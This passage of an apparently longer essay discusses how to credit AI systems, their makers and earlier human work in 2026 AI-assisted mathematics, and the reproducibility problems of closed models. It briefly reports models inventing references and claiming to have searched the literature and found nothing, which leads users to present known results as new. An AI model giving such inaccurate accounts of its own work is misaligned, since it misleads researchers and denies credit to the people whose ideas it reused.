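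OpenAI has not said who "OpenAI" is. The name might cover only the people who trained the model, or also those who had left by May, the contractors who graded its answers, and the sales staff who brought in the money for the computers. ATLAS prints its members' names, so each of them shares the blame if the paper is wrong. Fortnow would have OpenAI list everyone who worked on the model and name a corresponding author to handle the legal questions.

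A list of names would fix that problem, but it would also credit people who weren't working towards the result. Physicists built ATLAS to study particle collisions, so someone who worked on its magnets was working towards what it found. OpenAI's staff built a general-purpose model, and an engineer who made its training more efficient contributed to the unit distance theorem in the same way as to everything else the model is used for, probably without thinking about the theorem. This engineer would not be an author under ICMJE's criteria, and that seems right. Stanford's treatment of its engineers suggests a better approach, in which the people who built the system sign a paper describing it and later papers cite that paper.

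### Naming the model as the discoverer

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a very old problem in algebraic geometry. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reported that he thanked one "close friend", Akhil, for raising the question and another, the AI model Fable, for doing the work while the World Cup final was on. Fable 5 was already publicly available, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Alpöge's thanks were a joke, but they credited the person who asked the question and the model that answered it, and gave hardly any credit to him as the user.

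OpenAI took the same position more formally in August, when it published ten results from Astra, which Quartz (2026) described as the company's next major model, not yet released. Harris reproduces the company's statement in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but credited the mathematical arguments to its system. In its view, crediting people with a proof that came entirely from an AI system would misrepresent what the system did and what human intellectual work is.

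This is clearer than the author line in May, because it separates the source of the ideas from the people who vouch for them. OpenAI continued to credit its models after that, attributing new results to GPT-6 Astra when it released that model in September (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026). The same week, it credited a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, to an internal model that it described only as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). This second attribution seems to tell readers little, because crediting a model amounts to crediting the company if nobody outside it can tell which model it was.

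Harris objects that OpenAI expressed "deep respect" for the signatories of the Leiden Declaration and then contradicted their view that credit belongs to humans. One of the Declaration's authors told him privately that it was clever and extremely political of OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and no credit. Harris also notes that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes leading computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human and does not currently allow collective authorship. OpenAI would therefore have to name people to publish any of the ten results with ACM.

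Harris is right about the contradiction, though as one of his readers replied, it's possible to respect people and disagree with them. But OpenAI also has a point, because if Chen and his colleagues had signed the May paper in the ordinary way, readers would have assumed that the ideas were theirs. Springer Nature forbids authors to give that impression or to list an AI system as an author. The only way to satisfy both rules with a fully AI-generated proof is for people to sign the paper and state plainly that the ideas are not theirs.

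Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who co-wrote the companion paper with eight others, would go further and open authorship to AI. He had not signed the Leiden Declaration by the end of July, partly because of its clause on the humanity of authorship. In the objection Harris quotes, Gowers imagines an AI system that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and formalizes its own solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts them. He argues that no human would then have earned credit for the results or need to answer for them. Thomas Hales told Harris that he was not endorsing the Declaration for the same reason. Both cite the unit distance result as one whose legitimate author is an AI.

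Their case for credit is fairly convincing. The companion paper calls the theorem "due to an internal model at OpenAI" and quotes the model's reasoning as it turned to the decisive idea: "Number fields deserve a closer look." (Number fields are extensions of the ordinary fractions.) Erdős's grid comes from one simple number field, while the model's proof uses an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated ones. Most experts had believed the conjecture, and mathematicians give one another credit for combining known methods in a surprising way. That supports crediting the model even though Bubeck himself told Scientific American that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", and Alon and colleagues trace crucial ideas to earlier number theorists.

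Gowers's argument about responsibility is weaker. A proof checker establishes that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not whether the paper describes the theorem fairly, cites the right people or should be published. OpenAI released Lean proofs of all ten August results, but Scientific American reported that experts who read the papers still grew frustrated with their academic rigour. Somebody other than Astra has to answer those complaints.

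Harris's test for authorship is intention. He argues that if a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. The model's result was not a fluke of that kind, since OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing. Harris would presumably answer that a reliable machine need not intend anything either. But people often discover things by accident, so a lack of intention is a better reason to deny a model authorship than to deny that it made a discovery. Harris doesn't think argument will settle the matter. He regards authorship as a social convention and expects mathematicians to decide by political means who can be an author.

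Another worry is that naming a model is just free publicity. Guo thinks authors should disclose what their tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, but should not normally advertise a particular product. In Computational Complexity's *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026), Gasarch imagines a company that hires three people to solve a problem and then says its AI did it, to attract funding. A commenter on Silicon Reckoner guessed that OpenAI hopes one of its models will eventually win a Fields Medal or something similar, and added that nobody pays their fare to the train, although the train does most of the work.

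Gasarch's scenario is a reason to ask for evidence, such as the prompts and raw output, whenever a company credits its model, but it's not much of a reason to leave out the model's name. A reader who wants to test the model needs to know exactly which one it was, so Guo's rule would remove useful information along with the advertising. It would be better to give the name and version in the methods section and let others praise the model.

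András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks it matters less than many of his colleagues believe whether a discovery comes from people, AI or both. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding of mathematics. He compares mathematicians who would exclude AI to cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks but prefer the experience of running the experiments. He also separates the need for proper attribution from complaints about competition. An AI company that competes to solve a problem may annoy others working on it, but that alone doesn't mean it has denied anyone credit.

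Juhász accepts that people may still value a human proof as a human achievement, as they value handcrafted goods. This seems a good argument for naming the model. A "handmade" label is useless if factories can use it too, so mathematicians who care about human proofs have the most to gain from an accurate record of which proofs are human.

### Four levels of AI contribution

Most AI involvement falls somewhere between a spelling check and the unit distance proof. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes four levels of involvement, each with a different form of credit.

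| Level | What the AI does | Example | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Carries out computations that a person specified | AlphaFold predicting a protein's structure | Citation, or a mention in the methods |
| 2. Assistant | Suggests or filters options, and a person decides | A language model used for brainstorming | Acknowledgement with details of the model |
| 3. Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and a person validates them | AI "co-scientists" | A structured statement of the AI's contribution |
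| 4. Autonomous discoverer | Does the research from start to finish and originates the core findings | Autonomous laboratories | A mandatory AI contributor section, plus a statement of which humans are accountable |

Piochi would not make AI an author at any level, for the usual reason that nobody can hold it accountable. But he argues that banning AI authors without crediting them some other way gives researchers a reason to hide what the AI did and take the credit themselves. The fourth level therefore names the model as discoverer and holds people accountable for the paper. This is roughly what OpenAI did in August, except that Piochi wants the accountable people named.

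He also considers the case where the humans cannot explain the AI's reasoning. They would then be accountable for the procedure they used to validate the result, for being honest about its limits, and for deciding to publish. This is workable for an experiment that others can repeat, but it would let someone who understands only the output of a proof checker sign a proof as an author, which the mathematicians at the Harvard summit wanted to prevent.

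Piochi's other hard case is an autonomous system that makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. He would give authorship to humans, and compares this to awarding prizes to the scientists who built a telescope or detector rather than to the instrument. When the instrument is a company's model, its builders work for the company, and its user may be a customer who typed one sentence. Piochi doesn't draw this conclusion, but if builders of instruments deserve the prize, Bubeck's colleagues have a stronger claim than the user. He does recommend that funders treat building scientific AI systems like building experimental apparatus, which would reward builders without adding them to every author line.

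### When a provider's staff should be co-authors

Outside researchers have to decide this whenever a company's employees help them. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, worked with Jim Bryan and Balázs Elek on how spheres can sit inside flag varieties, spaces that describe nested sequences of lines, planes and so on. Freddie Manners and George Salafatinos, then at Google DeepMind, joined them. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), they used two systems built on Google's Gemini, the public DeepThink and the non-public FullProof, which Salafatinos developed.

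All five signed the paper, and they give an unusually good account of how they got the result. In Bryan, Elek and colleagues (2026), in *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps*, the steps were as follows:

1. Bryan, Elek and Vakil conjectured a formula for the number of maps of a certain kind, and supported it with calculations in conventional software.
2. The team split the problem into smaller ones of increasing difficulty. The AI systems solved some special cases but could not generalize their own solutions.
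3. One of those solutions built up the maps in stages, and the number of choices at one stage turned out not to depend on a complicated detail of the stage before. On reading it, the mathematicians saw that this should hold at every stage.
4. They gave the systems a new set of questions that hinted at this strategy. The systems then proved the conjecture, and later a stronger theorem.

The team wrote the paper from scratch, apart from clearly marked AI output in an appendix. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that the model's proof of the simpler case was "the real thing", because its clarity gave the team a new idea. "Who is that idea due to?" he asked. He believed he would have found the proof given enough time, but then said he wasn't sure.

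The steps answer part of his question. The key observation was in the model's solution, but the model failed to extend it, and the mathematicians saw that it was general. When two people work like this at a blackboard, there is often no fact about which of them had the idea, and they both sign the paper, but here only the mathematicians can sign. *Research after AI* describes how a person can be responsible for a paper "and still be unsure whether I am the source of its central insight." Vakil's doubt affects how much praise he should get, but not whether he should be an author, since he helped pose the problem and the team turned the model's special case into a general strategy.

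Salafatinos's place on the author line is easy to defend if he took part in that work as well as building FullProof. If he had only handed over the system, a citation would have been enough. The team thanked other DeepMind staff, including Adam Brown and Vinay Ramasesh, for "supporting, advising and enabling" the project. Under ICMJE's criteria, most help of that kind belongs in the acknowledgements. The account of AI's role doesn't specify what Manners did, which one line in a contribution statement would have fixed.

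A second case in Quanta Magazine involved less work by the provider. Jordan Ellenberg asked Adam Wagner at DeepMind to run AlphaEvolve, another system that was not publicly available, on a problem about shuffling cards. It ran overnight and produced a short program. Ellenberg and four other mathematicians studied the program and realized that it described enormous hypercubes (cubes in many dimensions), which they had not asked AlphaEvolve to find. If Wagner only ran the system, he would deserve warm thanks but not authorship. If he also worked out how to pose the problem so that AlphaEvolve could make progress, he would have helped design the study and should be an author, provided he also helped with the paper and agreed to answer for it.

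In other papers, it is hard to separate the provider from outside researchers. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) presents case studies of research with Google's model. Its authors include Google researchers, academics from more than a dozen institutions, and several people who list both Google and a university. Fortnow, one of the academics, co-authored the paper with Google staff three months before he proposed that users of a released model need not make its maker a co-author. His proposal is consistent with that paper's author list as long as the Google researchers were included for their own work and not for their employer's model.

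Outside researchers might be tempted to offer authorship in exchange for early access, and a provider might be tempted to ask for it. ACM prohibits both gift authorship and purchased authorship, and authorship given for access would be at least one of these. ACM also bans ghost authorship, which includes leaving out a provider's employee who did real intellectual work so that the result looks more independent.

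## The case for crediting the human work behind the output

A paper can also fail to credit the people whose published ideas the model used, and they may not know the project exists. The argument for crediting them is that a model learns from published work and can return somebody's idea without its source. A user who hasn't read the source can't tell this from a new idea. So whoever publishes the output as new ought to look for the source first and cite it, as the Leiden Declaration recommends.

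Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, explains why models won't reliably credit human work by themselves. A language model produces text piece by piece, generally keeps no record of which documents a passage draws on, and may invent references when users ask for them. Mossel also describes a subtler problem, which arises when a user asks whether a result is known. Models usually avoid claiming a discovery, but they report that they searched and found nothing, and the user then declares the result new. Mossel calls the outcome *automated plagiarism*, meaning misattribution caused by how a model generates text rather than by anyone's intent. He accepts that models sometimes cite their sources correctly and that common knowledge needs no credit.

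### The missing sphere-packing citation

This became a public dispute in August 2026, when OpenAI released its ten results. One of them concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space with a very large number of dimensions. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published an influential way to attack this problem in 2003. Suppose the centres of the balls are at least distance 1 apart, in d dimensions. You then look for a function f with two properties:

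- f(x) is zero or negative whenever x is at distance 1 or more from the origin;
- its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves, is never negative, and is positive at the origin.

Any such function proves that the balls fill at most a fraction (v/2^d) × f(0)/f̂(0) of the space, where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A better function lowers this limit.

It is hard to find good functions because any change to f also changes f̂, often in a complicated way. The Mellin transform makes the relationship simpler. If f depends only on the distance r from the origin, its Mellin transform is

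M(s) = ∫ f(r) r^(s−1) dr, taken over all r > 0.

Replacing s with d − s in the Mellin transform of f and multiplying by a known factor gives the Mellin transform of f̂. Astra's proof uses this to work out the best limit on ball packing that Cohn and Elkies's method can give in high dimensions, according to OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, which an AI model wrote after reading the original reasoning. The balls fill at most about 2^(−0.6044d) of the space, which improves on the rate in a bound from 1978.

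Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, and Cohn had already applied the Mellin transform to these functions in 2016, but OpenAI didn't cite their paper. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) complained that OpenAI had presented the step as its first innovation. When he searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", the 2016 paper was the first result, although OpenAI's announcement ranked above it an hour later. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he accused the company of disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and said that this "points to research misconduct."

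Miller is right that OpenAI should have cited the paper, but the charge of misconduct is harder to support. In *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing*, Cohn and Miller (2016) used the transform for a different purpose, to study the best functions in 8 and 24 dimensions. They conjectured, for example, that M(4) is exactly 1/15 in 8 dimensions. They credited the formula that connects f and f̂ to a textbook, so if Astra took anything from them, it was the idea of applying a textbook tool to these functions. Scientific American wrote that OpenAI's proof "hinges on" an argument from the 2016 paper. The proof does need this step, but readers might wrongly conclude that Cohn and Miller had most of the proof. Miller himself compared the case to that of an academic who announces a stunning result "while plagiarizing less-critical details".

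Miller also thinks the similarity shows that OpenAI trained its models on the 2016 paper. It probably did, but a model that knew the textbook and the work of Cohn and Elkies could also have combined them on its own. Outsiders can't settle this because, as Mossel points out, none of the major commercial providers publishes its training data. Miller's written statement is milder about OpenAI's motive than the magazine quotation. He suggests that OpenAI was either careless about citations or unable to find the right ones, neither of which would be deliberate, and says he would like to believe the second explanation.

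### Sofic groups, and what the announcement left out

Another of the ten results concerns groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is *sofic* if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as you like. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for more than 25 years nobody knew of a group that wasn't sofic. Astra's proof that one exists relies on two earlier results, which the Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics (2026) in Budapest explained roughly as follows:

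1. In 2016 Gábor Kun, who works at the institute, studied the networks that approximate groups with a strong rigidity condition called property (T). He showed that, after a negligible change, such a network splits into pieces that are each very well connected.
2. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom showed that if a good enough approximation has only one such piece, any group that commutes with the original one must itself resemble finite groups closely.
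3. Astra found a way to match up Kun's separate pieces and extract a single one, so that the result of Kun and Thom applies. It then chose a commuting group, called Thompson's group V, that does not resemble finite groups in the required way. This is a contradiction, so the group containing both of them can't be sofic.

OpenAI had announced that the ten problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Most readers would take this to mean that people were stuck, which is hard to reconcile with a proof that depends on a paper from 2019. A defender could say that "on the main result" leaves room for progress on tools, since Kun and Thom had not found a non-sofic group.

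The paper itself was much fairer than the announcement. The Rényi Institute, which had every reason to defend its own researcher, reported that OpenAI's manuscript names Kun's theorem and the Kun–Thom theorem as the two principal inputs to this part of the proof. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and blamed a "big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible." So Scientific American was too harsh in saying that both the sphere-packing and sofic results used earlier ideas without properly citing them. For sofic groups, the problem was mainly the announcement, and OpenAI's publicity staff could have avoided it by using the citations in their own company's manuscript.

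It also seems wrong to conclude that Astra contributed little. Thom, whose work with Kun it used, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary." In *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, Fournier-Facio (2026) thinks the novelty is more in the statement of the key proposition than in its proof. He writes that experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the proposition but might not have thought of it, whereas an AI model has the time to try many statements and see which are useful. Within a week, Kun and Thom had posted a new paper that cites and builds on OpenAI's proposition.

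Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reported that Thom asked publicly in September whether his private ChatGPT sessions had also contributed to the proof. His published paper deserves credit whether or not they did.

### OpenAI's reply and corrections

On 3 August, OpenAI withdrew its claim about a decade without progress, two days after making it. A spokesperson repeated to Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness, and added that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week. But Miller's complaint was not about correctness. The standards expected of human mathematicians also include citing earlier work and replying to people who point out missing citations. OpenAI's paper gave no contact address, and Miller wrote on 16 August that he still had no response.

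The company handled its October release more carefully. It consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published the results with a procedure for revising papers and citations, and promised better citations in future releases, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The correction procedure is an improvement, but it still relies on neglected authors to notice and report omissions, which is a lot of unpaid work when there are hundreds of manuscripts to check.

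### Credit for the approach behind the fluid results

In September, two groups using AI announced results about whether a moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced results on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Twelve hours later, OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. The groups disputed some of the events leading up to the announcements, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that both had relied heavily on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

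Most people working on the problem had been using computer simulations to find a likely singularity and then proving that it was real. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that doesn't use computers in his 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a cascade that has a singularity. The official version of the problem requires the outside force that pushes the fluid to be smooth. The force is smooth for each layer, but it can become rough when the layers are combined. The remaining step was to get a singularity with a smooth force, and both groups using AI appear to have done so.

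Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal in the statement announcing his own results, where he had the most to gain from playing down earlier work. This is how the norm should work. The credit was public and prompt, and it went to named people for a particular idea. People who knew the field recognised the approach, so the credit did not depend on whether a model could identify its sources.

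Still, credit for the approach is not the same as credit for the theorem, and a citation can't do much about that difference. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, and one of its mathematicians put the cost at several million dollars. The two mathematicians who designed the approach could hardly have matched that. Martínez-Zoroa said he was very happy for Buckmaster, but that it would have been nice to do it themselves.

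### How often models reuse ideas without credit

These famous cases don't show how common the problem is. The best measurement comes from Gupta and Pruthi's *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025). They gave 13 experts a total of 50 AI-generated research documents about language models and machine learning, and told them to assume plagiarism and look for it. Thirty-six were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote on the experts' own topics. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to show what their systems could do.

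The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method corresponds one-to-one with that of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works. Only two documents got a 1. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4s and 5s as plagiarism, and emailed the earlier papers' authors to check. These authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including cases where the authors could not be reached, the figure was 18, or 36%.

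One of the confirmed cases was a showcase proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". It used the same method as a 2023 paper, with a "resonance graph" in place of the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in the earlier study missed this, probably because their job was to rate novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 24%. The experts did not score any human proposals in the same way, and many of those might also resemble earlier papers if an expert went looking. Telling people to presume plagiarism could raise the scores, and the authors who confirmed the cases may have been inclined to see their own work in them, although they sometimes lowered a score. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. The model also dates from 2024, and a proposal for an experiment is very different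 from a proof. The study shows that uncredited reuse can be common and hard to see, but not how often Astra does it.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software can find the sources. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could see both the original and the copy, they recognised about 89% of the copies. When they first had to find the original through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for Claude and 69% for GPT-4o. OpenScholar, a research tool with a database of 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies they were tested on. Finding the right paper is therefore the hard part, and a clean report from a plagiarism checker is very weak evidence that an idea is new.

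Generated ideas are easier to trace to their sources when researchers know which texts the model was given. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) traces ideas back to papers supplied to the model. The paper still warns that the ideas may reproduce earlier work, and says users should keep a record of the sources. Nobody outside the provider can do the same tracing for papers that were only in a closed model's training data. Mossel cites good evidence that models can repeat training text word for word, but says only that he expects the same to be true of ideas.

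### Whether it is plagiarism if nobody knew

An accusation of plagiarism can mean that somebody copied or that somebody presented a known idea as new. The second can be true without the first. If you rediscover a theorem independently, you have copied nothing, but you still have to cite the earlier proof once you learn about it. OpenAI therefore owed Cohn and Miller a citation whether or not Astra got the step from their paper.

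Failing to credit a source does not always deserve blame, since people forget sources too. A mathematician may hear an idea in a seminar and years later sincerely believe it was their own. Colleagues generally forgive this if the author corrects it quickly. Fournier-Facio needed similar corrections to his response to OpenAI's paper, which he first posted on the evening of the announcement. Two colleagues pointed out missing citations, and another told him who had first noticed the connection between the algebra and the groups in OpenAI's proof. He thanks them all and adds that this part of doing mathematics works only "when the author is named and lists an email address".

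However, a mathematician who forgets a source has a better excuse than someone who publishes a model's output, because the mathematician doesn't know that a source is missing, while the model's user now has good reason to expect it. If a colleague knew that they often mistook other people's ideas for their own, we would expect them to check before publishing. The model also draws on fields that its user has never read, so the user won't even vaguely recognize the idea. In my view, an honest first omission is not misconduct, but publishing without checking for sources is negligent, and failing to correct the omission after someone reports it is worse.

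### How hard authors should look

No search can find everything, so the standard has to be what a competent specialist would find with reasonable effort. Miller's example clearly meets that standard, because he searched only for the names of the method and the tool, and anyone who thought the combination was new should have tried that search. The connection that Fournier-Facio learned about from a colleague is a less clear case. As far as he knows, two mathematicians first noticed it independently in 2004. OpenAI's account of how the ideas came together cites neither of them, but a specialist had missed them too, so it would be harsh to call the omission negligent.

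Authors should therefore search the literature for each important step, not only for the final theorem. In the August cases the theorems were new, and the disputes were about what went into them. Authors should also ask a specialist and allow enough time for an answer. Fournier-Facio saw an early version of the sofic paper on 31 July, one day before the announcement. OpenAI said the tokens Astra needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, so it could easily have afforded a longer literature search.

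A clear write-up makes the search easier. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses another of the ten results, which concerns a problem he had worked on. He complains that the paper spends a long time on routine set-up and then introduces its crucial step deep in the text, as if it were obvious. He also asks to hear from experts who find the calculations familiar. These experts will have trouble recognising an idea as theirs if they can't find it in the paper.

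Mossel suggests some stronger remedies, including limits on feeding scientific papers to commercial models until those models attribute reliably, and a longer delay before new work becomes public. The delay would not have helped here, since the papers at issue were seven and ten years old, and it would also keep new results from other scientists. It seems best to follow his simplest suggestion and carefully check the literature for a model's answer, or a close variant, before taking credit for it.

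### Citation rather than co-authorship

Crediting source work does not settle who should be listed as an author. Fortnow points out that researchers cite the work they build on without making its authors co-authors, and there is no obvious reason for AI to change that. Kun and Thom did not write OpenAI's proof or agree to answer for it, and supplying an important earlier theorem is not enough for authorship.

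Authors can still choose to be generous. A mathematician writing in Monash Lens (*Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*) had spent more than two years with collaborators searching for a certain mathematical object. Aluna Rizzoli then found it in 43 hours of computing, using a method from an OpenAI model. Rizzoli could have published alone but invited them to write a joint paper. They became authors by joining in the work, not as compensation for having been beaten to the result.

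A citation doesn't show how much a source mattered. A theorem that made the proof possible gets the same kind of bibliography entry as a standard reference book. Authors can explain the difference in a few sentences, as *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) shows. Its acknowledgements say that Harjas Sandhu obtained the construction with AI on 7 October, that it was based on OpenAI's earlier breakthrough, and that the second author worked through the proof to make it readable. They list the ingredients that came from OpenAI's paper and mention an independent AI-assisted proof by another pair. They also thank Ian Agol for pointing out that earlier work by Dvir was relevant to the crucial interpolation argument.

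## The case against relying on closed models without justification

Unlike a proof, an empirical result may be impossible to check without the model used to produce it. For example, a political scientist might ask a company's chatbot to sort a million posts into angry and calm, and report that anger has fallen. Some researchers think nobody should study a closed model, or use one to measure, classify or simulate something, without giving a reason.

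Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) state their demand in the title of their article, *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. This requirement makes open models the default without banning closed ones. A researcher who wants to use a closed model has to explain why, as they would if they dropped part of a dataset.

Spirling (2023) had given the main reasons a year earlier in *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science*. Spirling asked how a group that wanted to replicate a study could know whether the model's training data would be the same, or whether the company would still support the technology. Spirling also objected on ethical grounds that the unknown training texts might include private messages between social media users, or writing by children who cannot legally consent to sharing it. Making the results reproducible would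 not answer that objection.

Two papers made the argument more specific in 2026. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer et al., 2026) applied it to psychology and recommended that psychologists prioritise open models and standardise how they report their use of models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) worked out how open a model must be to support each kind of conclusion about it.

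| What the researcher wants to do | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check by other means | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if researchers can also separate the model from the software around it | Yes |
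| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle, if the provider also reveals more than the text of the replies | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, but researchers may also need the training data or code |

Most of the mathematics of 2026 falls in the second row, so this argument is not a reason to reject those theorems. Some mathematicians have asked companies to stop testing unreleased models on advanced mathematics, but for other reasons. The problem arises in the rows below the second.

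### How researchers can lose a result

The provider can retire the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, a code-writing model that predates the coding agent of the same name. Researchers had used it in about a hundred papers, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, and nobody outside the company would have been able to rerun their experiments. After widespread criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would continue to support the model for researchers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Their continued access depended on the company changing its mind within days.

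When a company retires a model, the harm to earlier research depends on how the researchers used the model and what they kept. If they used it to label texts and published the texts with the labels, readers can still check the labels by hand. If they studied the model's own behaviour or used it in place of human participants, only the old outputs remain, and nobody can try a different question.

A provider can also change a model while keeping its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to identify prime numbers, and their performance varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Even when a provider announces such a change, readers cannot tell which version a study used if its authors report only "GPT-4". Unannounced changes are worse because even careful authors cannot report them.

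Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to find out how often this happens. For more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints (online connections for sending requests to a model) from 10 providers. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first pieces of its reply. These probabilities normally fluctuate a little, so the researchers counted only abrupt shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

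Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models that companies were running for customers. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes, and xAI's 14 had only one. Most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models, which makes the imbalance less striking. The method also works only where a provider reveals the probabilities. Still, public weights don't protect researchers who rent the model from somebody who can alter it. Michaelov and colleagues write that commercial hosting of open-weight models resolves the versioning problem, but that claim looks too optimistic. Researchers who want a fixed model should keep their own copy of the weights and control the computer that runs them.

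Some changes to closed models are accidental. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. The bugs went undetected for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). A researcher using that model to label texts at the time could not have known which labels to distrust.

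The model may also behave differently because of instructions that the researcher can't see. Providers put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before whatever the user types, and most keep it secret. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, on 16 April 2026 that told the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the new line had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the line on 20 April.

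Even a 3% drop could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. The drop did not affect people who used the API, which lets programs send requests directly to the model, so researchers have good reason to use the API unless they are studying the product itself. However, Michaelov and colleagues warn that an API can include filters and other components that outsiders cannot separate from the model.

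Finally, the provider may have trained the model on the test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from real open-source projects, and AI companies commonly reported scores on it when they released a model. OpenAI says in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it.

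Part of the reason was that the test had faults. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that remembered the original fix could pass a check that a correct but different answer would fail. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and nobody could say how much of that rise came from better programming. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that pass rates on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Outsiders who cannot see the training data will also struggle to tell how much of this rise came from better programming.

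Outsiders can catch obvious cases of a model being trained on a test's answers by asking it to recite them, but a model that can't recite the answers may still have learned from them. Researchers can also cause this problem themselves. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023) points out that commercial licences let companies collect prompts and use them to improve their models. A psychologist who tries out a new questionnaire on a chatbot may therefore be adding it to the training data for a later version.

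Closed models also prevent some measurements altogether. To test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, a researcher who has the weights can compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and to the same sentence with an error. Most closed models return only text, so the researcher would have to ask the model which sentence is correct. Michaelov and colleagues object that this tests a different skill, answering questions about language, and that it probably favours larger and more heavily trained models. Comparing models this way could make a closed model look better than it is.

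### A silent update that looks like a finding

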